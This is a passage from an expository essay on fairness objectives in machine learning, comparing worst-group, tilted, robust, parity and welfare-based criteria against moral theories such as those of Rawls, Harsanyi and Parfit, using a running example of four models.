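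Cousins shows that this problem is general. Subtracting losses from a constant turns them into benefits, but no constant makes the two approaches agree in general, except at the extremes. These are the plain average, where the model with the fewest errors also has the most correct predictions, and the worst-group objective, where the group with the highest error rate also has the lowest accuracy. Between them, which model ranks best depends on the constant. Squared error is harder to convert because it has no maximum to subtract from, and subtracting it from a very large number makes everyone's benefit look nearly the same, which brings the objective close to the plain average. Nonlinear conversions can restore the ranking, but Cousins sets them aside because they bias estimates made from a sample.

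A deployer who promises to favour the worst-off therefore has to say which quantity the promise applies to, and what counts as zero for that quantity, before anyone can tell which model the promise supports.

### Exponential tilting and what it means

Engineers more often use a related formula, which Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, proposed as a simple extension of average loss:

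$$\frac{1}{\tau}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\tau \ell_i}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on case $i$ and $\tau$ is a number called the tilt. When the tilt is close to zero, the formula gives roughly the average loss, and as the tilt grows, the result approaches the largest single loss. In training, each case has a weight proportional to $e^{\tau \ell_i}$, so cases with larger losses have more influence. If we put the two groups' error rates into the formula, weighted by group size, A ranks first for tilts below about 2.8, B for tilts from there to about 230, and C for tilts above that.

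Tilting depends on the differences between losses, whereas the power mean depends on their ratios. Adding ten percentage points to every error rate would leave the ranking under tilting unchanged, but the power mean with $p = 1.5$ would favour A instead of B. Doubling every error rate would leave the power mean's ranking unchanged, but it would halve the tilt at which B overtakes A.

Tilting has several possible justifications. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (Rigobon, 2023) interprets it as caution. Someone with an equal chance of becoming any person in the data, and a constant aversion to uncertainty about her loss, would rank models exactly as the formula does, with $\tau$ measuring that aversion. The paper also notes that the objective is utilitarian if the harm to a person grows exponentially with their loss. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated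 Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (Carey and Wu, 2025) classifies tilting as egalitarian, along with other methods that aim for similar performance for everyone. A prioritarian could defend tilting without accepting any of these views, on the grounds that reducing a loss matters more morally when the loss is large.

These views differ on what evidence would count against tilting. If a hospital found a perfect measure of harm and used it as the loss, a utilitarian would have no reason to tilt, but a prioritarian still would. If patients turned out to enjoy taking risks, the argument from caution would fail, but the prioritarian argument would be unaffected. "Egalitarian" seems the least suitable label, because tilting always ranks C above D, whereas someone who cared only about equality between the groups would be indifferent between them.

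Rigobon tried a range of tilts on five public datasets, using logistic regression, a simple method for estimating probabilities. On Florida arrest records and on data about crime in American communities, more tilt reduced the largest individual loss and raised the average. On the other three datasets, it did little to reduce the largest loss, and on one of them, about credit card defaults, it had almost no effect. On the arrest records, more tilt also raised both the average and the highest of the racial groups' losses, so protecting the worst-off individuals can harm the worst-off group. Rigobon measured these results on the training data, so they show what the formula does to a model but not how it would affect new people.

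The tilt can also be negative, so that cases with high losses count for less. Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, tested both signs on data that arrived one case at a time. A negative tilt suppressed the influence of corrupted data, while a positive tilt helped the model find more members of a rare class with little increase in false alarms. In choosing the sign, an engineer therefore decides whether to treat high-loss cases as people who need help or as errors to ignore.

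### The difference principle and error rates

Papers on worst-group objectives usually cite John Rawls. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues call their method a direct instantiation of his theory and treat predictive accuracy as a resource to share out. Rawls's difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society. It is narrower than their paper suggests, because it applies to the basic structure of society, meaning the main political, legal and economic institutions that shape people's prospects. Rawls did not offer it as a rule for each decision made within those institutions.

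Rawls measured advantage by primary goods, which include rights and liberties, opportunities, the powers that come with offices, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. He gave two requirements priority over the difference principle, that everyone have equal basic liberties and that everyone have a fair chance at positions of advantage. Rigobon acknowledges that the principle assumes both are already met, and that this may be false in real societies.

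Accuracy is not one of Rawls's primary goods, and the group with the highest error rate may not be the least advantaged. Suppose the minority in the running example consists of the hundred richest people, whose finances are so unusual that the model often gets them wrong. A worst-group objective would make predictions worse for the 900 poorer people to improve them for the richest hundred, which is close to the opposite of what Rawls had in mind.

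The principle is more relevant to a credit score that nearly every lender uses, because such a score could affect people's income and opportunities throughout their lives. Applying the principle would mean choosing the scoring system that leaves the least advantaged with the most primary goods over a lifetime. The evidence would include the cost of credit and what happens to people after a refusal, as well as error rates.

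Some formal versions also change what the principle requires. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) expresses Rawlsian fairness as minimising the variance of average utility between groups. That makes C and D equally good, since both have a variance of zero. By this measure, C is also better than a fifth model with error rates of 4% for the majority and 13% for the minority, even though the fifth model is better for everyone. The difference principle allows such inequalities, which is its main attraction over a demand for equality, discussed in the next section.

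### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls argued for his principles by asking what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society, their talents or even their idea of a good life. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari and colleagues (2018) use this purely imaginary situation, the "veil of ignorance", to argue that a fair decision system must do more than treat people equally. Someone behind the veil would also care about how well off people were overall and how much risk they faced.

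It is hard to put a deployer behind the veil of ignorance. Rigobon notes that people in a dataset already share some known facts, such as having all applied for a high-interest loan. They must also know which outcomes they want to avoid, or there would be no loss function to discuss. He argues that the veil is thinner still if people know how each group will fare but not which group they belong to, which is the kind of ignorance that suits a worst-group objective.

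John Harsanyi also placed an impartial observer behind a veil of this kind, but he concluded that she would rank societies by average utility. In a 1975 essay, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, he argued that judging every option by its worst outcome would be an absurdly cautious way to live. He gave the example of a person in New York who is offered a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying, and because the plane might crash, the maximin rule would require the person to stay in New York.

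The choice between B and C shows how extreme this caution can be. Someone with an equal chance of becoming any of the thousand people has a 10.5% chance of a wrong prediction under B and a 14% chance under C. Choosing C raises her risk by four percentage points if she turns out to be in the majority, which is 90% likely, and lowers it by one point if she is in the minority. She would prefer C only if her caution were the equivalent of an exponent above 33.

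Rawls answered that people behind the veil would have no basis for assigning probabilities, and that they would be choosing institutions for life, some of which could be intolerable. A deployer knows how large the groups are, so it would have to choose to ignore the probabilities. An error rate of 15% instead of 14% is also unlikely to make someone's life intolerable. Caution is a much stronger reason to reject A, which gets 40% of the minority wrong, but even a modest exponent of 2 is enough to reject it.

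Hashimoto and colleagues accept that their approach inherits the standard criticisms of Rawls. They attribute the charge of extreme risk aversion to Mueller and others, and cite Harsanyi for an alternative, utilitarianism with diminishing returns. On that view, avoiding a loss does more good for someone whose losses are already large. A utilitarian like Harsanyi, as well as a prioritarian, could therefore favour the middle of the power-mean family, where B comes first, if the facts about harm support it.

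### When people leave a service that fails them

So far the thousand people have stayed put. If they can stop using the service, the choice of objective affects who is in next year's data. Hashimoto and colleagues modelled a company that regularly retrains on whoever still uses its product. If group $k$ has $n_k$ users and an average loss of $r_k$, its size in the next round is

$$n_k^{\text{next}} = n_k\,\nu(r_k) + b_k$$

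where $\nu(r_k)$ is the proportion who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers.

Suppose the company starts with 800 majority and 200 minority users and in each round uses the model with the lowest average error. Everyone who gets a wrong prediction leaves, and 80 majority and 20 minority newcomers join in each round. The company first chooses B, which has the lowest average error when the minority makes up a fifth of users. But B drives away 15% of the minority in each round and only 10% of the majority. After six rounds the minority's share is below one-sixth, so A now has the lowest average error and the company switches to it. Under A, 40% of the minority leave in each round, and the group's share eventually settles at about 3%, even though it still makes up a fifth of newcomers.

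Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a fair starting point can be unstable in this way even when the groups are the same size and have the same loss. In their simplest example, the model makes one prediction for everyone, and the right answer is −1 for half the users and 1 for the other half. Predicting 0 is equally bad for both groups. If a few users from one group leave, the prediction under squared loss moves slightly towards the larger group's answer, and whether the imbalance then grows depends on how sensitive people are to the loss. Under absolute loss, the prediction jumps to the larger group's answer, because the best prediction is the median, which is now that group's answer.

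A worst-group objective would prevent this, but the company may not know who belongs to which group. The paper's solution is distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst average loss over many reweightings of the same data. Its authors limit how far the weights can move from equality, using a measure called the chi-squared divergence. If the company believes that every group makes up at least a certain share of its users, it can set the limit wide enough to include the reweighting that counts only that group. The worst case is then at least as high as the loss of every group, so keeping it low protects them all. In practice, training minimises

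$$C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\ell - \eta,\,0)^2\right]} + \eta$$

over both the model and the cut-off $\eta$. The constant $C$ is larger when the company wants to protect smaller groups. Cases with a loss below the cut-off have no effect on the model, and for the rest, the excess over the cut-off is squared.

The researchers first tested this in a simulation with two groups that each gained 1,000 newcomers per round. A single straight boundary classified both groups well, but the best boundary for either group alone classified the other correctly only half the time. When the model minimised average loss, random fluctuations eventually tipped it towards one group. On most runs, accuracy on the other group dropped sharply after about 300 rounds. Robust training kept it at about 80%, and accuracy was 75% even for a minority of 1%.

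They then tested text autocompletion on 366,361 tweets, which they divided into African-American English and what they call Standard-American English. They trained five systems with average loss and five with the robust objective, varying the share of African-American English from 10% to 90%. The systems were bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it and are far simpler than anything in use today. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one system. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. Fifty workers tested each combination of dialect and system, giving 1,000 reports.

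The researchers used these answers to simulate repeated retraining. Robust training raised median satisfaction in the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while both fell slightly in the majority dialect. Surprisingly, satisfaction with the robust system was higher in the minority dialect than in the majority one. Workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than with common words, so the training loss was an imperfect measure of what users wanted.

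This is reasonable evidence that robust training can make a system more pleasant for people whose language is rare in the data. It is much weaker evidence about who would leave, because the researchers assigned workers to a dialect instead of recruiting people who spoke it, and people who say they would keep using a product may not do so. The researchers also inferred the whole retraining sequence from the survey, since running it with real users would have been too expensive. They warn against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the hidden "minority" it protects may differ from the groups known to suffer discrimination.

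### Wrong labels that look like a minority

The robust objective gives more weight to people with high losses, but losses can be high for different reasons, including wrong labels. Suppose 1% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, and a good model gives a probability of 99% to the right answer in every case. The log loss is about 0.01 for a correctly labelled case and about 4.6 for a wrongly labelled one. With a tilt of 1, each wrongly labelled case has 99 times the weight of a correctly labelled one, so the wrongly labelled 1% has half of the total weight, and training would pull the model towards the wrong answers.

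A genuine minority of 1% that the model misunderstands could produce the same losses as bad data. Hashimoto and colleagues recognise this problem and leave open whether any algorithm can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to bad data. Li and colleagues report that tilting can handle outliers and fairness together. A negative tilt within each group reduces the influence of corrupted cases, and a positive tilt between groups favours the worst-off. This requires knowing which cases belong to which group.

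With the zero-one loss, looking at individual losses does not even favour the minority. The mean of this loss determines its whole distribution, so a rule that uses only the distribution cannot take account of which group bears the errors. Conditional value at risk, a common measure from finance, is the average loss among the worst-off fraction of cases. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, 2021) explains its connection to tilting. For the worst-off tenth of the thousand people, it is 85% for A, which makes only 85 errors, and 100% for the other three models, so minimising it would select A. Wang and colleagues raise a similar worry, that the "least advantaged" group found this way may consist mainly of misclassified cases rather than a disadvantaged community.

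Recording group membership would help, but the law often discourages it. According to Wang and colleagues, European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, and American creditors must avoid discrimination without collecting data on applicants' race. People may also withhold this information, sometimes because they fear discrimination.

### Fitting small groups too closely

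Where the groups are known, a deployer can minimise the highest group loss directly. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues studied this method, called group distributionally robust optimisation, in large neural networks in 2019 and found that it did little good by itself. Such a network can learn every training case, so every group's training loss is close to zero and there is no worst group left to improve. The network may still make many mistakes about new people from small groups. To reduce those mistakes, the researchers needed stronger regularisation, meaning measures that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as penalising large weights more heavily or ending training earlier.

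Simpler models can have the same problem. Cousins trained linear classifiers on American census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, using five racial groups and exponents from 1 to 32. The data were about 85% White, and with $p = 1$ the model did badly for small and traditionally marginalised groups. Raising the exponent mainly helped Black people at first, who were nearly 10% of the sample. Higher values sharply reduced the loss for Native Americans, who were about 1% of the sample and had started with an even higher loss. Performance on new data also generally improved for these groups, but by less than on the training data, and this gap grew with the exponent.

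When a group is small, there is little evidence about what would help it. Cousins proves a general bound on how far a power mean in a sample can be from its true value. For a model chosen before seeing the data, with losses between 0 and 1 and 400 people sampled from each of five groups, the bound is about 8 percentage points with 95% confidence. A high exponent can make the choice of model depend on one person's label. For example, if the error rates of models B and C came from a test on 100 members of the minority, the worst-group objective would select C because C made 14 mistakes and B made 15.

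*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) still lists large networks as an open problem for robust methods in general. The theorems that bound the gap between training and population loss require a limit on the model's flexibility, and the usual measures of flexibility do not work for networks with more parameters than they need.

### Groups that are harder to predict

Even with unlimited data, one group may have a higher loss than another under every possible model, because some outcomes depend on chance or on facts that nobody recorded. Using a worst-group objective then means accepting even a tiny reduction in this group's loss, no matter how much it raises the losses of the other groups.

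Carey and Wu treat this kind of unpredictability as a sign of disadvantage. They study federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, and they weight each organisation using an estimate of the uncertainty that no model could remove. Their examples include a rural hospital with few brain scans and a poorly funded one with low-quality scans. The rural hospital could benefit greatly from training with the others. Extra weight may help the hospital with poor scans much less, because a better model cannot recover details that the scanner missed.

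One remedy is minimax regret, which subtracts the loss that a group cannot avoid. It measures the gap between each group's loss and the lowest loss that any available model would give that group, then chooses the model whose largest gap is smallest. Among models A to D, the lowest error rates are 5% for the majority and 14% for the minority. The largest gap is 26 percentage points under A, 5 under B, 9 under C and 11 under D, so minimax regret selects B.

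Han and colleagues argue that minimax regret still fails when groups differ in how much a model can reduce their loss. They used the 2018 American Community Survey to predict the incomes of full-time workers in North Dakota from their ages. Using age rather than just predicting the average income could reduce the loss about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret achieved 82% of the possible reduction for non-white workers, but it increased the loss for white workers by 74% of their possible reduction.

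Their alternative is to maximise the smallest relative improvement. For group $g$, this is

$$\frac{r_g^{\text{base}} - r_g}{r_g^{\text{base}} - r_g^{\text{best}}}$$

where $r_g$ is the group's average loss under the model in question, $r_g^{\text{base}}$ is its loss under a simple baseline prediction, and $r_g^{\text{best}}$ is its loss under the best available model for that group alone. In North Dakota, this rule gave both groups 57% of their possible improvement. It also guarantees that no group does worse than under the baseline, provided the baseline is one of the available models.

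Han and colleagues think of the groups as bargaining over which model to share, with the baseline as the outcome if they fail to agree. For two groups, their rule matches a solution to bargaining problems that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. Under suitable conditions on the models and the loss, it is the only rule with all of these properties:

- No other model is better for one group and at least as good for the other.
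- The groups' names do not matter.
- Changing the units or the zero point of a group's loss does not matter.
- Adding new models never harms a group, as long as the baseline and the other group's best possible result stay the same.

No rule satisfies all four conditions when there are more than two groups. Han and colleagues therefore modify the last condition and break ties by comparing the second-worst group, then the third-worst, and so on.

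For models A to D, suppose the baseline gets 20% of the majority and 44% of the minority wrong. B then gives the majority 67% of its possible improvement and the minority 97%. C gives them 40% and 100%, and A gives the minority only 13%. B has the highest minimum, so the rule selects it and avoids the exchange that Harsanyi would have found absurd. But if the baseline got 15.5% of the minority wrong, B would give the minority only 33%, which is below C's minimum of 40%, so the rule would select C. Whoever chooses the baseline can therefore affect which model is selected without changing either model.

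Groups often differ in how much they could gain. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, feature and grouping by race or sex, and found that in 26% of them one group could gain more than twice as much as the other. They don't claim that their rule is always best, and suggest that deployers first decide which conditions matter most in their situation.

Groups that get the same fraction of their possible improvement can also get different amounts. In North Dakota, the most a model could do for non-white workers is about 10 units, where 1 unit is the most it could do for white workers. When the objective changes from minimax regret to relative improvement, white workers gain about 1.3 units and non-white workers lose about 2.5. A prioritarian would want to know which group was worse off to begin with and how much a unit was worth to each, but relative improvement doesn't depend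 on either.

The rule also takes the best available model for each group as given. A minority may be hard to predict because its outcomes are more random, or because the deployer chose features that suit the majority. If a bank records mortgage payments but not rent, it may predict repayment poorly for people who have always rented. The possible improvement in its predictions for them would then look small, and the bank could achieve most of it while still making many mistakes about them. It would have to record rent payments to find out how much better it could do.

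## Requiring parity between groups

Under model A, the minority's error rate is 40% and the majority's is 5%. A worst-group objective counts against A because 40% is high. A parity constraint counts against it because the two rates differ, whatever their level. Such a constraint requires that

$$|\,q_1 - q_0\,| \le \varepsilon$$

where $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the two groups' values of some rate, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap the deployer will tolerate. The deployer then minimises average loss among the models that meet this condition.

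### Which rates should be equal

In *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, Leben (2020) gives hypothetical figures for a model that classifies prisoners as high-risk or low-risk before parole decisions.

| | White prisoners (600) | Black prisoners (200) |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk and reoffend | 270 | 90 |
| High-risk and do not reoffend | 30 | 10 |
| Low-risk and reoffend | 20 | 50 |
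| Low-risk and do not reoffend | 280 | 50 |

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. The model satisfies this because it classes half of each group as high-risk. Under this idea of equality, a person's group should make no difference to their chance of a given decision, even if the groups' recorded outcomes differ.

Parity in error rates requires a model to make mistakes equally often in each group, among people with the same outcome. Among prisoners who did not reoffend, the model wrongly classed 10% of white prisoners (30 of 310) and 17% of black prisoners (10 of 60) as high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it missed 7% of white prisoners and 36% of black prisoners. Someone who objects to these gaps thinks people who behave alike should run the same risk of a mistake. Computer scientists call parity in both rates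 "equalised odds". They use "equality of opportunity" to mean that everyone who is qualified has an equal chance of a positive prediction, when that prediction is something people want, such as a job offer.

Equal calibration treats equality as applying one standard of evidence to everybody, so it requires a prediction to mean the same thing in each group. In both groups, 90% of the prisoners classed as high-risk reoffended, so a parole board could draw the same conclusion from that label whatever the prisoner's race. The low-risk label fails this test, because 7% of the white prisoners classed as low-risk reoffended, compared with 50% of the black prisoners.

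A public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending in the United States, was about this choice. The news organisation ProPublica accused the tool of bias because its false positive rates differed between black and white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool's positive predictions were equally reliable for both groups.

Each criterion also makes assumptions about who deserves what. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck et al., 2022) spells them out for a bank that requires equality of opportunity between men and women. The bank assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone who gets one. It assumes that only people who would repay have a claim to a loan, so what happens to defaulters doesn't matter. It also assumes that equality is worth having even if both men and women end up worse off.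 Someone could reject any of these assumptions and still care about discrimination.

Aequitas, a toolkit for checking models for bias, offers a simple rule for choosing which error rates to compare between groups. The rule is to compare how often each group is punished undeservedly if the decision is a punishment, and how often each group wrongly misses out if it is a form of help. Leben objects that this allows any amount of inequality in mistakes that favour the person being judged, such as releasing dangerous prisoners, and ignores the public, who may be harmed by those mistakes.

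### Why the rates cannot all be equal

In the parole example, 48% of the white prisoners reoffended and 70% of the black prisoners did. These are the groups' base rates, meaning the proportion of each group who have the outcome. In 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova showed that differing base rates force a choice between kinds of parity. Her argument rests on an identity that holds for any group:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

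Here $b$ is the base rate, $v$ is the proportion of positive predictions that are correct, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same $v$ and FNR but different $b$, their FPRs must differ, unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives.

If the parole model's developers kept $v$ at 90% for both groups and improved the model until it missed only 7% of black reoffenders, the same share as for white reoffenders, the false positive rate would be 24% for black prisoners and 10% for white prisoners. If the developers instead gave both groups the white prisoners' error rates, 96% of the black prisoners classed as high-risk would reoffend, compared with 90% of the white ones, so the label would be stronger evidence of reoffending for black prisoners.

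Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for models that give people probabilities. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not. Call these two averages $x$ and $y$. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

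$$b = b\,x + (1-b)\,y, \quad\text{which gives}\quad b\,(1-x+y) = y$$

If $x$ is 0.8 and $y$ is 0.2, only a base rate of 0.5 satisfies the equation. In general, only one value of $b$ works, so two groups with different base rates cannot both satisfy the equation. The exception is a model that predicts perfectly, with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds when the groups have different base rates. If both groups have the same error rates, a larger proportion of the group with the higher base rate will get positive predictions, unless the predictions carry no information about the outcome.

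These results don't favour any of the criteria. They also concern recorded base rates, so a deployer who satisfied a criterion on biased rearrest data could still violate it on actual reoffending.

### Making both groups worse off

The gap between the two groups' error rates is 35 percentage points under model A, 5 under B and zero under C and D. Ranking the models by this gap alone would put D ahead of B, even though D makes 54 more wrong predictions for the majority and one more for the minority. It would also rank C and D equally, although D makes more errors in both groups.

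A deployer who minimised average loss subject to strict parity would choose C over D, so the constraint does no harm of this kind as long as C is available. But engineers can only choose among the models they have found. If they had not found C, the constraint would require them to use D and reject B.

Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism, and Derek Parfit gave it its best-known statement. If equality is good in itself, then a disaster that reduced everyone to the level of the worst-off would be an improvement in one respect. Larry Temkin accepts this conclusion but replies that equality is not all that matters, so D can be better than B in one way and still much worse overall. This position is reasonable, but a deployer who has made parity an absolute requirement cannot appeal to it.

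Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" more broadly, to include cases where only the better-served group loses and the other gains nothing. They argue that the usual methods lead to this because parity requires equal rates but does not specify how high they should be. A hospital could achieve demographic parity by flagging everyone for cancer or by flagging no one. Engineers therefore look for the most accurate model that equalises the chosen rate, and they lose the least accuracy by changing the least certain predictions in both groups.

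If a screening model misses more cancers in black patients than in white ones, engineers can equalise the miss rates by flagging more black patients or clearing more white ones. Flagging a black patient with a 45% risk, whom the model would have cleared, adds 0.1 to the expected errors, because the chance of a mistake rises from 45% to 55%. Flagging one with a 30% risk adds 0.4. Clearing a white patient with a 55% risk adds only 0.1. Once the engineers have flagged the black patients with risks near 50%, clearing white patients therefore reduces accuracy less than flagging more black ones. As a result, a white patient who is more likely than not to develop cancer may go without follow-up, with no benefit to any black patient.

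Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this with two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, using slightly changed versions of the toolkits' introductory examples. Both toolkits reached parity partly by making the results worse for the better-served group. The researchers also cite a study of image classifiers by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by finding fewer positive cases in every group. Reports on fairness often give only the gap, which is not enough for a reader to tell C from D.

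### Hu and Chen on tighter constraints

Hu and Chen studied how tightening a parity constraint affects each group's welfare, which they measured by the proportion of the group's members who got a positive prediction. Their proof concerns support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary chosen to keep cases well away from it. Exact parity constraints are hard to optimise under, so Hu and Chen used a common substitute that limits the covariance between people's group membership and their distance from the boundary to $\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ is supposed to be fairer.

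If the deployer reduces $\varepsilon$ very slightly, the boundary moves and the training loss rises, but nobody's prediction changes, so both groups are as well off as before and only the deployer is worse off. If the deployer keeps reducing $\varepsilon$, someone's prediction eventually changes. Hu and Chen give conditions under which this person loses a positive prediction. Her group is then worse off, the other group is unaffected, and the deployer has gained nothing. The looser constraint therefore Pareto-dominates the stricter one, and anyone who always prefers the stricter constraint will sometimes make some people worse off and no one better off.

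In this proof only one group loses at a time, but two such changes in a row, one in each group, would leave both worse off. Hu and Chen looked for such effects in the Adult data set, a standard set of American census data for testing predictions of whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. They traced the results for men and women as $\varepsilon$ rose from zero to about 0.175, where the constraint stopped making a difference. Neither group's welfare consistently rose or fell. They report that a stricter constraint can reduce positive predictions for both groups, and they mark examples of dominated settings on their graph.

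### What the result depends on

Like Hu and Chen's welfare weights, this result assumes that a positive prediction always benefits the person who receives it. In the parole example a positive prediction harms the prisoner, so losing one would leave her better off, and tightening the constraint would have helped her group and harmed the deployer. Hu and Chen's measure also counts a loan that ends in default as a full gain. In the Adult data, the prediction that someone earns more than $50,000 neither helps nor harms her until somebody uses it to make a decision.

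The number of positive predictions must also be able to change. If a university had exactly 500 places, any place lost by one group would go to the other, so the admission rates of both groups could not fall at once.

The substitute constraint raises a different problem, because lowering $\varepsilon$ can widen the gap between the groups' rates. This happens when the person who loses her positive prediction belongs to the group that already had the lower rate. The fault then lies with the substitute, which does not track the equality it stands for, so an egalitarian has no reason to defend the result. If the person belongs to the group with the higher rate, the gap narrows and the levelling-down objection applies in full.

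The result is a good reason not to assume that a smaller $\varepsilon$ is better for anyone. It does not show how often tightening a constraint would hurt people in practice, which depends on the data and on how the deployer uses the predictions.

### Parity as a warning sign

One reply to the levelling-down objection is that parity was never the goal. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that parity measures are helpful for diagnosis, because a gap may be a sign that a system harms some groups more than others. They object to choosing models by the size of the gap, and quote Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

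Pulse oximeters, for example, overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin during the COVID-19 pandemic, which delayed their treatment. If a hospital's model relied on such readings, engineers who noticed that it missed more cases among these patients than among white patients might trace the gap to the faulty device. Making the predictions worse for white patients would close the gap without fixing the device.

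On this view, a gap between groups is evidence that something may be wrong, but it can mislead. A model can have unequal false positive rates simply because base rates differ, as Chouldechova's identity implies. Rates can also be equal when something is wrong, for instance if biased labels make a model look equally accurate for both groups. Someone who treats parity as evidence therefore needs a separate account of what counts as wrongful treatment, and must investigate before changing the model.

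### Equality with a floor

An egalitarian could also keep parity as a goal but limit what deployers may do to achieve it. Baumann and colleagues suggest requiring equal welfare only as long as no group is worse off than it would have been without a fairness requirement. This makes levelling down impossible, but in the running example it also rules out every alternative to A. Without a fairness requirement, the deployer would use A, under which the majority has an error rate of 5%. B, C and D all raise that rate, so none of them would be allowed, and the minority would be left with an error rate of 40%.

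An absolute floor avoids this problem. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints", which require a system to perform acceptably for every group, and call the result "levelling up". If no group may have an error rate above 15%, only B and C qualify, and a deployer would choose B if it cared most about accuracy or C if it cared most about equality. A 20% limit would also admit D, while a 10% limit would rule out every model, so the deployer would have to find a better one or do without. Choosing the level of the floor is therefore a value judgement that can matter as much as parity itself.

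Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, set a different limit. They discard every model that another one Pareto-dominates and choose the fairest of the rest by whatever measure the deployer prefers. To do this, they train a model on a weighted sum of the groups' losses and adjust the weights to minimise unfairness. No weights make D the best model, so this method cannot select it. If the measure is the gap in error rates, the method selects C, or would select B if the engineers had not found C.

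Tanji and colleagues also trained models to predict employment from three samples of American survey data, adding a penalty for unfairness to the average loss. In all three samples, the penalty led to models that were dominated, meaning that another model did at least as well for both men and women and better for at least one of the two groups. The penalty concerned individuals rather than gaps between groups, so the result is only indirect evidence about parity constraints.

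Neither B nor C dominates the other, so we cannot choose between them by discarding dominated models. We still have to decide whether equality is worth the extra errors, and many people would think 36 more errors in the majority group too many to accept for closing a gap of 5 percentage points.

### Equalising welfare

The remaining reply is that predictions may have been the wrong thing to equalise. Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with a new cancer drug that cures everyone who takes it but gives some patients severe side effects. A treated patient loses no healthy life if she avoids side effects and 0.8 of a year if she has them, while an untreated patient loses 0.4 of a year. Treatment is therefore better only for patients with a more than 50% chance of avoiding side effects, and the hospital treats exactly those patients.

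The drug's trials did not represent the minority well, so its members are more likely to have side effects and fewer of them get the drug. To achieve demographic parity, the hospital could treat more minority patients, including some with only a 40% chance of avoiding side effects, but this would raise those patients' expected loss from 0.4 to 0.48. It could also refuse the drug to majority patients with a 60% chance of avoiding side effects, which would raise their expected loss from 0.32 to 0.4. If it did both, each group would be worse off.

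Baumann and colleagues therefore separate the measure of welfare from what they call the pattern of justice, the rule for how welfare should be distributed between groups. They describe four patterns, which the table applies to the running example, assuming that a wrong prediction does the same harm to everyone.

| Pattern | What it requires | Models selected |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarianism | Equal welfare for the groups | C and D |
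| Maximin | The highest possible welfare for the worst-off group | C |
| Prioritarianism | The highest weighted sum of the groups' welfare, with weight $k$ above 1 on the worse-off group | B if $k$ is below 4, C if it is above |
| Sufficientarianism | Every group's welfare above a threshold | B and C, if the limit is 15% errors |

The prioritarian formula in this framework adds the two groups' averages without adjusting for group size. Each minority member therefore counts nine times as much as each majority member even before the extra weight, which is why A is never selected.

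Standard parity criteria all follow the egalitarian pattern. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a dissertation that includes this framework, also reports cases where constraints meant to improve fairness left some subgroups significantly worse off.

Measuring welfare prevents the mistake in the drug example, but egalitarianism can still lead to levelling down. Suppose a wrong prediction harms a minority member twice as much as a majority member. The expected harm under B is then 10 units for each majority member and 30 for each minority member. A model with error rates of 30% for the majority and 15% for the minority would equalise the harm at 30 units each, but it would triple the majority's errors without reducing the minority's.

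Parity between groups also does nothing about differences within them. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) states the egalitarian criterion for individuals, requiring the same welfare for everyone who is equally deserving. Under C, both groups have an error rate of 14%, but the rate might be 28% for half the minority and 0% for the other half. The deployer would still have achieved parity, but people in the first half would have gained nothing from it.

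## Rights as constraints on optimisation

A hospital could promise that no group of patients will face an error rate above 20%, and keep that promise no matter how many extra errors this causes in other groups. The limit would work like a right. Under a prioritarian objective, enough small gains to other people could still outweigh a group's losses.

### Side constraints and the separateness of persons

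In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two ways for a moral theory to include rights. The first, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights", makes respect for rights a goal, so the best act is the one that leads to the fewest or least serious violations. The second treats rights as side constraints, which limit what someone may do in pursuit of any goal, even preventing violations by others. Suppose an angry mob will kill several people unless the police punish someone for a crime. If respect for rights is a goal, the police should perhaps frame an innocent man, but a side constraint against punishing the innocent forbids this.

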